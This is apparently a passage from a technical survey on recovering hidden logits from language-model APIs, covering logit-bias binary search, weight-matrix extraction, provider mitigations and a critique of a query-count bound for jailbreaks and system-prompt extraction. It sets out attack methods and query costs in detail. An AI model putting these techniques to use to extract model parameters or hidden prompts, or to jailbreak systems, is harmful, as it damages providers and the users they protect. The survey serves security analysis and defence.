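Suppose a chat model that labels emotions answers "Joy" with a probability of p = 0.10 for a certain text. The share of "Joy" in n replies has a standard error of

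√(p(1 − p) / n)

or 0.015 for 400 replies. The attacker's estimate will usually fall between 0.07 and 0.13. This shows that "Joy" is an unlikely answer, but it can't guide a search that makes small changes. If an alteration raises the probability from p₁ = 0.10 to p₂ = 0.11, the number of replies the attacker needs for each version of the text is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

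The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The attacker therefore needs about 15,000 replies per input, or 30,000 to compare two inputs. An attacker who sees exact log-probabilities needs one query per input, because the change from −2.30 to −2.21 is directly visible.

Larger changes are much easier to detect, because the formula for the number of replies divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 takes only about 200 replies per input. Sampling is therefore more useful to an attacker whose alterations have large effects.

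Estimating a word's probability by counting how often it appears in sampled replies is least useful for rare words, and a targeted attacker's chosen word is usually rare at first. Estimating a probability to within 10% of its value takes about 900 replies if the probability is 0.1, 100,000 if it is 0.001 and 100 million if it is one in a million. If "truck" has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the caption of the dog photograph, an alteration that makes it a hundred times more likely would be large progress, but 400 replies would almost certainly not include the word either before or after the alteration.

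### How a token bias becomes a measurement

Some services let users add a number, called a logit bias or token bias, to the logits of chosen tokens before decoding, for example to keep a word out of the replies. OpenAI allows values from −100, which usually blocks the token, to 100, which effectively forces it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who can set this bias can recover logits even if the service returns no scores.

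Take "dog" and "puppy" again, with logits of 3 and 1. Under greedy decoding the model returns the token with the higher logit after any bias. If the attacker adds a bias b to "puppy", the model returns "puppy" when 1 + b is more than 3, that is, when b is larger than the gap between the two logits. Each reply therefore shows whether the gap is above or below b. An attacker who knows only that the gap is between 0 and 5 can halve the range with every query:

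| Bias on "puppy" | Token returned | Gap must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | puppy | 0 and 2.50 |
| 1.25 | dog | 1.25 and 2.50 |
| 1.88 | dog | 1.88 and 2.50 |
| 2.19 | puppy | 1.88 and 2.19 |

Ten queries would narrow the estimate of the gap to a range of about 0.005. The attacker learns only the differences between logits, but these are enough to compute every probability, because adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the softmax.

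A token bias also lets an attacker measure progress that doesn't change the caption. When an alteration lowers the probability of "dog" from 88% to 55%, the logit gap shrinks from 2 to 0.2, and the attacker can measure both values. HopSkipJump's binary search finds a distance between images, but here the bias acts directly on the logit, so the bias at which the output flips equals the hidden logit gap.

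Measuring one token at a time wastes most of what a reply reveals. If the attacker biases 300 tokens at once and the model returns token k, then

z_k + b_k ≥ z_j + b_j

for every other token j. One reply thus gives hundreds of inequalities, and combining those from many replies narrows the possible range of every logit. Carlini and colleagues first set each bias to the middle of the token's current range. But tokens with wide ranges then win too often, so many replies tell the attacker little. Their best method chooses the biases so that all the tokens have a more equal chance of winning.

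| Method | Attacker reads | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens against a reference token | top five log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | returned token | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, middle of each range | returned token | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, balanced chances | returned token | 18.0 | 3.7 |

If 7.2 bits corresponds to an error of about 0.007, an attacker would need nearly 200,000 sampled replies to match the accuracy that the binary search reached with ten, for a token with a probability of 10%. The binary search works equally well for rare tokens, as long as the allowed bias is large enough to make them the model's top choice.

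The numbers in the table apply to one position in the text, and a ten-word caption has ten positions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even the best method that reads only the returned token would need 370,000 queries to recover all the logits at one position. An attacker who only wants to know whether the score of "dog" is falling relative to that of "puppy" can ignore the other 99,998 tokens.

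### The counting bound

Carlini and colleagues also calculated how much any such method could be improved. Their argument only counts possible answers, so it applies whichever biases the attacker chooses. It is a simple argument related to the mutual-information bounds in the next section.

Suppose each of the l logits can lie anywhere in a range of width B, with every value equally likely and no logit depending on another. To find one logit to within an error of ε, the attacker has to pick out one of B/ε possible values, which takes log₂(B/ε) bits of information. All l logits together take l times as much. A query returns one of l tokens, so it provides at most log₂(l) bits. Dividing the information needed by the most that one query can provide gives

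number of queries ≥ l · log₂(B/ε) / log₂(l)

OpenAI's service accepted biases on at most 300 tokens per query. The reply could then be one of those 300 or the likeliest of the rest, so Carlini and colleagues replace log₂(l) with log₂(300), which is 8.2. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log₂(l) would be 16.6, so the limit on biases roughly doubles the minimum. With B = 100, the minimum number of queries per logit is

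log₂(100/ε) / log₂(300) ≈ 0.81 + 0.12 · log₂(1/ε)

This gives a lower bound of 1.53 queries per logit for 6 bits of precision and 3.57 for 23 bits. Carlini and colleagues say their best method uses about one query per logit more than the bound. At the method's precision of 18 bits, the bound is 3.0 and the method used 3.7, so a perfect method could save at most a fifth of the queries under these assumptions.

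Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are unrealistic. Real logits probably cluster around a typical value instead of spreading evenly over a range of 100. An attacker who knew that they all lay within a range of 25 would need two fewer bits for each, which lowers the minimum by about a quarter of a query. The true minimum for real models is therefore probably lower than the reported one, and the best method may be further from that minimum than it appears.

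The bound also assumes that the attacker sees only the returned token. The method that reads the top five log-probabilities needs a quarter of a query per logit, far below 1.53, because each reply contains several precise numbers. On these figures, hiding the log-probabilities but leaving the token bias in place means an attacker needs about 15 times as many queries to recover the logits.

### What the attack recovered

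The paper's title refers to what Carlini and colleagues did with the logits once they had them. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W with l rows and h columns to produce the l logits. The hidden dimension h measures the model's width and is much smaller than the vocabulary size l. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model LLaMA, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

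The 32,000 logits for a prompt therefore can't vary freely. Once the attacker has collected logits for h different prompts, the logits for any further prompt are a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The attacker can find h by counting how many of the collected lists are linearly independent. On five of six open models, the estimate was within 1 of the true value. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

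The same lists of logits reveal W only up to an unknown h × h matrix G. A model with the matrix W·G, and internal numbers transformed to compensate, would produce exactly the same logits, so the attacker can't tell the two models apart.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. For under $20 in total, they recovered W in this form for two older models, ada and babbage, which have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimensions of babbage-002 (1,536) and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct but asked them not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. One sentence in the paper says that extracting W worked on all five models, but the results mark it as not carried out on babbage-002 and the GPT-3.5 models, to protect their weights.

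All of these results used the top five log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the methods that read only the returned token could recover logits, but did not use them against the five OpenAI models. Finding a hidden dimension of 2,048 takes at least 2,048 logits for each of 2,048 prompts, or about 4.2 million logits. At the rates in the table, that means about a million queries with log-probabilities and about 16 million without.

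In the LLaMA example, W holds about 2% of the model's weights. The attack did not recover any other layer, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to the earlier layers, because those aren't linear. They also see no immediate practical consequences of learning W, and they leave open whether it would help other attacks.

Knowing W·G would at least reduce the number of measurements needed for each new prompt, because the logits of about h tokens would then determine all the others. For LLaMA, 4,096 measurements would replace 32,000. The counting bound doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the logits are independent. For the attacks on captions and chat replies, though, the logits matter much more than W, because they are the scores that a score-based attack needs.

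### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their services. The cheapest method had used token biases to lift unlikely tokens into the top five and then read their log-probabilities. OpenAI stopped biases from affecting the log-probabilities it reports, though an attacker could still use a bias to make a token more likely to appear in the output.

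That left only the slower method, which worked because the bias still determined which token the model returned. Carlini and colleagues developed their score-free methods for this kind of restriction.

A provider could remove token biases, but developers use them for legitimate purposes, such as restricting a model's output to certain formats. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing them with a list of forbidden tokens, which would support some of those uses and still prevent their attack. Under greedy decoding, an attacker who forbids "dog" and gets "puppy" learns that "puppy" came second. Repeating this reveals the order of the tokens but not the differences between their scores.

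Adding noise to the logits is another option, but it makes the outputs less useful too. The noise would also have to stay the same whenever someone repeats a prompt, or the attacker could average it away.

Carlini and colleagues point out that temperature can also reveal logits, although they didn't test this. Under softmax, the log odds between two tokens equal the gap between their logits divided by the temperature, T. If the gap is 10, the less likely token appears about once for every 22,000 appearances of the other at T = 1, but once for every 148 at T = 2. An attacker who can raise the temperature to 2 can therefore measure the log odds with far fewer replies, then multiply them by 2 to recover the gap.

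### Access in late 2026

Two pages from November 2026 show what OpenAI and Anthropic offer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* is a guide for developers. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's service call Claude models. For Google's Gemini models, the most recent evidence comes from developers on Google's forum, in particular J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and the contributors to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*

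| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning turned off | OpenAI |
| Claude, through the compatibility layer | no | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | J_Kvt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reports conflict | forum users |

OpenAI's reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless the effort is "none". GPT-5.6, from the previous generation, offers that choice, but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI's guide only implies that log-probabilities are available at "none". In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who tested two earlier models reports getting them at that setting, except when the request also required output in a fixed structure.

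Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way for developers to see why the model chose one word over another. Forum users later reported that requests for log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly started failing, with an error message that the model didn't support them. One user reported the same failure with Gemini 2.5, but another, J_Kvt, still got log-probabilities from 2.5 Flash. They may have tested on different days or through different services, so it is unclear whether the 2.5 models still provide them.

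Attackers lose the scores when providers withdraw log-probabilities, though providers may not have done so because of attacks like Carlini and colleagues'. The error message in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* gives reasoning as the obstacle, and a contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the gap back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

It is less clear whether any GPT-6 model accepts token biases. OpenAI still lists them in its general reference for developers, with the same range from −100 to 100. But OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings can differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, and the GPT-6 guide doesn't mention biases. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried each setting on an earlier chat model found that it accepted token biases but refused log-probabilities, a combination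 that lets an attacker recover logits from the returned token.

Anthropic's compatibility layer accepts requests that set token biases or ask for log-probabilities, but the biases have no effect and the log-probabilities field comes back empty. By contrast, the request format for Weights & Biases' service includes both settings, though this doesn't show how each model behind the service handles them.

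### Why the controls matter

Anthropic also restricts sampling. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and the compatibility layer treats anything above 1 as 1. These models also reject any top_p value except 0.99. This parameter limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to the chosen value. The attacker therefore can't switch to greedy decoding or raise the temperature to bring out rare tokens.

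A temperature of 1 lets an attacker estimate probabilities by counting words. The top_p limit raises the estimates by at most about 1%, so a word with a probability of 0.10 would appear in no more than 10.1% of replies. The limit affects rare words much more, because a token outside the top 99% of probability never appears. The layer also returns only one reply per request, so 400 replies take 400 requests.

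If a model reasons before it answers, each reply follows a different line of reasoning, so the share of replies that start with "Joy" is an average over those lines of reasoning, not the output of a single softmax. That average is the chance of getting the answer, which may be enough for an attacker who wants a particular answer, but it isn't the log-probability that the service is hiding.

The term "string-only" is therefore an incomplete description of an attacker if it refers only to the model's output. Two attackers may both receive one word per query and no scores. One can bias tokens under greedy decoding and measure the score gap between "dog" and "puppy" to within 0.005 in ten queries. The other can only change the prompt, at a fixed temperature of 1, and needs tens of thousands of replies to detect a change of one percentage point. Only the second has string-only access as the term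 is used here, because the first can also adjust the decoding.

A paper that claims string-only access should therefore report which decoding settings the attacker could change, since the same method can work on one service and fail on another. The coverage test for membership worked best at a temperature near 1, so it would work nearly as well on a service that fixes the temperature there. HopSkipJump needs the same input to get the same answer, so it would work much worse on that service.

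## How many queries each extra signal saves

Recovering logits is worthwhile only if it helps an attack succeed in fewer queries. Measuring the savings requires running the same attacks on the same models and changing only what the attacker sees. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) compares four levels of access: answer text alone, text with logits, text with the model's visible reasoning, and all three together. It reports that attacks needed about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with logits and a few dozen with reasoning. The paper also claims a law that gives the minimum number of queries from the information in each reply. The law is wrong as stated, but the query counts don't depend on it.

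### Measuring what a reply reveals

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. For a reply Z and a hidden property T, it is

I(Z;T) = Σ p(z,t) · log₂[ p(z,t) / (p(z) · p(t)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of reply and property.

Suppose a developer tosses a coin and writes either "red" or "blue" into a chat model's hidden instructions. An attacker asks for a colour, and the model names the hidden one 90% of the time. The two correct combinations then have a probability of 0.45 each and the two wrong ones 0.05 each. If the reply had nothing to do with the secret, all four would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is

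0.9 · log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 · log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.53 bits

If the hidden colour is one of two equally likely options, a model that always named it would leak 1 bit, the maximum possible, while a model that was right half the time would leak nothing.

According to Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem, an attacker who wants to identify T with an error rate of at most ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I_max

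queries, where I_max is the most that any single prompt leaks. Doubling the leak would halve this minimum, and reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% would double it.

### Seven models and three tasks

The experiment covered GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, two Llama 4 models and three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model. The attacker's three tasks were to extract a developer's hidden instructions (system-prompt leakage), to jailbreak the model, and to recover Wikibooks articles that the researchers had made the model forget (relearning).

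Kaneko and Baldwin used paraphrasing as a non-adaptive attack, in which earlier replies don't affect later prompts. Their two adaptive attacks were GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) and PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement). They capped each attack at 2,000 queries.

For hidden instructions and forgotten articles, an attack succeeded if the recovered text had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.80. ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. A ten-word reply that contains eight words of a ten-word original in the right order scores 0.80. For jailbreaks, an attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply, although this classifier missed most of the harm in Souly and colleagues' comparison.

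Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the mutual information by training a small network on top of RoBERTa, a public text encoder. They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the query count against the logarithm of the leak. If the query count is inversely proportional to the leak, the slope is −1. The slopes for the adaptive attacks ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 across the seven models, while those for paraphrasing ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

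### One query against a minimum of ten

The theorem fails in the simplest case. If the model always names the hidden colour, each reply leaks exactly 1 bit, and the attacker knows the secret after one query with no chance of error. Yet under the theorem, an attacker would need at least log₂(1,000) / 1, or about ten, queries to reach an error rate ε of 0.001. This number grows without limit as ε shrinks, even though one query is still enough.

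The theorem also fails for an attacker who sends no queries. Guessing the colour gives an error rate of ε = 0.5, for which the theorem requires 1/I_max queries, or 100 if the best prompt leaks 0.01 bits.

The mistake is in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of error to the information still missing. For a fair coin it is

h(ε) ≥ 1 − I(all replies; T)

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the uncertainty that an error rate of ε leaves. At ε = 0.001, h is 0.011, so the replies together must supply at least 0.989 bits. One perfect reply does that.

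Kaneko and Baldwin replace h(ε) with the larger log₂(1/ε) and conclude that the replies must supply at least log₂(1/ε) bits. The substitution is valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow. At ε = 0.001, the substitution gives 9.97 ≥ 1 − N · I_max, which is true for any number of queries, including none. Their conclusion would require the attacker to learn almost ten bits about a secret that contains only one. They in effect treat an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty as a lower limit on the information required.

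The same proof has a smaller gap. I_max is the most that a prompt leaks to an attacker who knows nothing yet, but an adaptive attacker may reach a point where a prompt leaks more. Suppose a service reveals a hidden bit only to someone who sends the right password. An attacker who is still guessing learns almost nothing from any particular password, but one who has worked out the right password learns a full bit by sending it. Defining I_max as the largest leak over everything the attacker might already know would fix this step, but not the misuse of Fano's inequality.

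### The version that holds

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a correct bound, for a secret with K equally likely values and replies that are independent of each other once the secret is fixed:

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I(Z;T)

The minimum number of queries depends mainly on the size of the secret. If the secret is one of a million possible prompts, the numerator is 16.9 bits at an error rate of 10% and 18.9 bits at 0.1%, so cutting the error rate a hundredfold raises the minimum by only 12%. The paper replaces the numerator with log₂(1/ε) whenever that is smaller. This keeps the bound valid for large K but makes it much lower, and the minimum appears to triple over the same range of error rates.

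*Demonstration of Exponential Quantum Speedup with Constant-Depth Compiled Circuits for Simon's Problem* (2026) uses the same kind of count for a player who queries a quantum computer to find a hidden string. It divides the entropy of the string by the information from the first query, and notes that the true number is typically higher because later queries reveal less.

For a continuous secret, log₂(1/ε) can be the right numerator if ε is the precision the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues' counting bound for logits has this form. But in their main text, Kaneko and Baldwin hold the precision fixed and let the probability of error shrink. Their formula then approaches a constant and doesn't contain the log₂(1/ε) they report.

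### What does control the error

With a two-valued secret, what matters is how differently the model replies in the two cases. If the model is right 90% of the time, the reply "red" is nine times as likely when the secret is red as when it is blue, so each "red" multiplies the odds in favour of red by nine. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of bits that one reply adds to the logarithm of these odds:

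D = Σ p₁(z) · log₂[ p₁(z) / p₀(z) ]

Here p₁ is the probability of each reply when the secret is red, and p₀ is its probability when the secret is blue. For the 90% model, D is 0.8 · log₂ 9, or 2.54 bits, nearly five times the mutual information. For a model that is always right, a single reply rules out the other colour, so D is infinite, while the mutual information is only 1 bit.

An attacker can use this by collecting a fixed number of replies and taking a majority vote. A related measure, the Chernoff information, then sets how fast the error falls as replies accumulate. The attacker can also keep asking until the odds are good enough, which statisticians call a sequential probability ratio test. This table gives the number of queries needed for an error rate of 0.001.

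| Model names the right colour | Bits per reply | Claimed minimum | Majority vote | Asking until sure, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 344 | about 230 | 90 |
| 51% | 0.00029 | about 34,500 | about 23,900 | about 8,600 |

Both methods need fewer queries than the claimed minimum in every row, so the formula does not give a true minimum. It is still a fair rule of thumb when replies reveal very little. In that case it gives the right order of magnitude, and the number of queries grows roughly as log(1/ε) divided by the leak.

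Kaneko and Baldwin use the sequential test themselves to argue that an attacker can match their bound. Their argument equates the mutual information with the average of the two divergences, one for each value of the secret. In the 90% example, however, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the average divergence is 2.54 bits. The attack meant to show that the bound is tight therefore needs far fewer queries than the bound's supposed minimum.

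This matters if a provider uses the formula to set query limits. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, suggests that providers can use rate limits to compensate for revealing more information. A provider that trusts the claimed minimum of 19 might allow ten queries when the attacker needs only five. The leakage estimates add to the danger because they are lower bounds on the mutual information, and dividing by too small a number overstates how many queries the attack needs.

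The formula grows as log(1/ε) for any leak above zero, so it does not contain the sharp transition the paper also describes, from about 1/ε queries when almost nothing leaks to only log(1/ε) once a little does. If nothing leaks about a fixed secret, no number of queries will help. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gives a practical example, in which an attacker trains a decoder to read a secret from sampled text. In the paper's simplest setting, the decoder never did better than chance on the models that resisted, at any budget tested.

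### Finding a secret or forcing a success

The coin toss is a fixed secret that the attacker wants to discover. In a jailbreak, the attacker instead wants the model to comply, and compliance is a property of each reply rather than a fixed secret. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes adversaries who infer hidden information from those who force a forbidden output.

In Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem, T exists before the first query and influences every reply, but in their experiment, T is a success label worked out from a reply. An early version of the paper assumes that each query comes with a fresh pair of Z and T, which suits a success label but contradicts the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin removed the sentence stating this assumption from the conference version but did not change the proof of the main theorem.

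If T is the success label of a reply, the formula can give the wrong number of queries. Suppose each reply succeeds with an independent probability of 1%. The reply determines the label, so the mutual information equals the label's uncertainty, h(0.01), or 0.08 bits. It is also 0.08 bits if each reply succeeds with probability 99%, because swapping success and failure doesn't change the uncertainty. For a 0.001 chance that every try fails, the formula gives 124 queries in both cases, but the attacker needs 688 in the first case and two in the second.

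The same argument casts doubt on the measured leaks. The moderation verdict on a jailbreak depends only on the text of the reply, so once the attacker has the text, logits and reasoning can't add information about the verdict. Yet the paper reports that they add about half a bit per query. Perhaps the network was too weak to predict the verdict from the text and did better with more input. Or perhaps T was the outcome of the whole attack. An early reply could well be informative then, but the paper doesn't explain how it would have paired replies with outcomes.

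### How the attacks used the logits

None of this affects the query counts, which come from running the attacks, but they do depend on how each attack used the information it received.

GCG normally needs gradients, which nobody outside OpenAI can compute for GPT-4o mini, so the version in this experiment uses token likelihoods instead. When the model returns logits, the attack gets the likelihoods directly. When it returns only text, the attack estimates them by sampling and counting words, the slow method from the previous section. The comparison therefore measures how many more queries a score-based attack needs when it has to estimate the scores. A tenfold saving is believable for such an attack, but it is weaker evidence about an attack designed for text from the start, like Occam.

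It is also unclear whether the sampled replies counted as queries. If they did, the cap of 2,000 would cover only one comparison between a prompt with a 10% chance of getting a certain word and a prompt with a 15% chance, since that takes about 1,400 replies. If they didn't, the figure of about a thousand queries for text alone is too low. The count is puzzling even with logits because, according to the paper, the search tests every candidate token at one position before moving to the next. If that means one query for each of 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the first position would use 50 times the cap.

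PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt after each reply. It gives that model the reply and, when logits are available, their average for the sentence. This average holds only a tiny part of the information in the logits, so PAIR can't show how much an attacker could gain from all of them. The reported results don't separate PAIR from GCG, so we can't tell which attack produced most of the saving in queries.

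Research on defences provides better evidence that token probabilities carry useful information before any text appears. *The Model's Tell* (2026) introduces a detector that uses these probabilities to recognise attempts to extract hidden instructions or documents. Its best version had an AUC of at least 0.94 on all eleven models tested, even when the attacks differed from those in its training data. This doesn't show how many queries an attacker would save, because the detector identifies attacks rather than improving them.

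### Runs that reached the cap

Kaneko and Baldwin don't say how they counted attacks that were still failing after 2,000 queries. Suppose that with text alone, 60 of 100 attacks succeed after an average of 400 queries, and the other 40 reach the 2,000-query cap. Suppose also that with logits, all 100 succeed after an average of 100 queries.

| Treatment of the 40 failures | Average with text alone | Saving from logits |
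|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 400 | 4 times |
| Count each as 2,000 queries | 1,040 | 10 times |
| Let each run until it succeeds, at 10,000 queries | 4,240 | 42 times |

The reported saving could therefore come largely from the choice of cap. The paper's conclusion makes this more likely, because it gives "thousands" of queries as the median for jailbreaks with the least access. With a cap of 2,000, a median that high would mean that about half the attacks never succeeded. The abstract's figure is about a thousand, but it covers all three tasks together. According to the conference checklist, the code accompanies the paper, so other researchers may be able to check whether the cap explains the saving.

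For hidden instructions and forgotten articles, the counts also assume that the attacker knows when to stop. They show when a good enough copy first appeared, as measured by ROUGE-L, which can only be computed with the original text. A real attacker doesn't have that text and might not recognise the copy among hundreds of invented ones.

### A slope of −1 without the theorem

The close fit to −1 is the paper's main evidence for its law, but a similar slope can arise without any attack learning from the replies. If each reply succeeds with probability p, the average number of tries is 1/p, and the mutual information between reply and label is h(p). Both change when something makes success more likely:

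| Chance of success per reply | Average tries | Bits per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.081 |
| 3.3% | 30 | 0.211 |

A line through these points has a slope of about −1.2. This is further from −1 than the published slopes, but it shows that repeated sampling alone should produce a roughly inverse relation. The flat slopes for paraphrasing also fit this explanation. Paraphrasing ignores the logits, so revealing them changes the estimated leak but not the number of queries.

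Kaneko and Baldwin also varied the decoding settings. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the estimated leak and raised the number of queries needed, while the slope stayed near −1. Repeated sampling could also explain some of the increase in queries, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that a higher temperature raises the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds.

The fit is also surprisingly good for estimates from a trained network. Random errors in the variable on the horizontal axis normally pull a fitted slope towards zero, so slopes this close to −1 would require very accurate estimates of the leak. The paper says that no slope differs significantly from −1, with all p-values above 0.05, but it lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. Because this is the smallest of several p-values, it isn't strong evidence against the law. The paper also says the listed slopes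 are averages over all three tasks for every model, but its description of the set-up says that GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were used only for jailbreaks.

Even a perfect slope would confirm only that the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak per query. If logits add half a bit to the leak and reduce the queries from 1,000 to 100, inverse proportion puts the leak at about 0.056 bits with text alone and 0.56 with logits. Multiplying queries by leak gives about 56 bits in both cases. If the attacks were close to the claimed minimum, this would equal log₂(1/ε), where ε is the failure rate, and ε would be about one in 50 quadrillion. Kaneko and Baldwin don't report the ε they used, but it can't have been that small. For a failure rate of 10%, the formula would give 60 queries with text alone instead of 1,000, so it doesn't predict how many queries a real attack needs.

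### When the model shows its reasoning

Visible reasoning appears to save the most queries, but its effect is the hardest to isolate. Kaneko and Baldwin got the reasoning by asking GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 to think step by step, which changes what the model does as well as what the attacker sees. A fair test would have the model reason in every run and show the attacker its reasoning in only some of them. Kaneko and Baldwin don't say whether the models also reasoned in the text-only runs.

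The reported savings don't agree either. In the abstract, reasoning alone reduces about a thousand queries to a few dozen, but in the results section, logits and reasoning together reduce the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten.

*When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) has a cleaner test, using membership inference. The researchers had another model shorten the target model's reasoning to five or six sentences, or to two or three. The same attack was weaker on the shortened versions. The target model had already produced its reasoning, so the shortening changed only what the attacker saw. This supports the idea that detailed reasoning helps an attacker, at least in this kind of attack.

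Reasoning can also contain the secret itself. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) studies assistants told not to repeat personal data from a prompt, and counts a leak if the data reappears in either the reasoning or the answer. By that standard, showing the reasoning gives the attacker a second place to find the data, so an attack can succeed sooner even if the attacker learns nothing that improves the next prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin don't specify whether their success tests covered the reasoning.

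Fewer queries don't necessarily make an attack cheaper, because providers also charge for reasoning tokens. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive model to attack because it produced about eight times as many reasoning tokens as visible ones.

### The bound in later work

The paper was a Spotlight at NeurIPS, and researchers have started to use its formula. In *Spore*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) study how to extract private data from AI agents' memory. They assume the bound holds, plot the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of attempts, and read the slope as bits leaked per query. They report more than 1 bit per query for GPT-5.4.

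This doesn't test the law, because any attack that succeeds half the time on each independent attempt has a slope of exactly 1 bit, whatever its replies reveal. Their success rates don't fit a constant slope either. On GPT-5.4, 31% of attacks had not yet succeeded after one attempt, 16% after two, 9% after three, 7% after four and 6% after five. By their method, the first attempt leaks 1.7 bits and the fifth only 0.16. A simpler explanation is that some secrets are easy to extract and others are hard, as with the prompts in Broadwater and Broadwater's study.

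Cui and colleagues also tested a version of their attack that uses the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. On the first attempt against GPT-5.4, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 69% for text alone. On GPT-5.4-mini, it succeeded less often than text alone, at 45% compared with 61%. However, the text-only version counts as successful if the secret is among up to 20 candidates, while the version with log-probabilities must choose one. The text-only attacker needed five or six guesses on average to find the secret among the candidates, so in this attack the extra signal mainly saves guesses after the query rather than queries.
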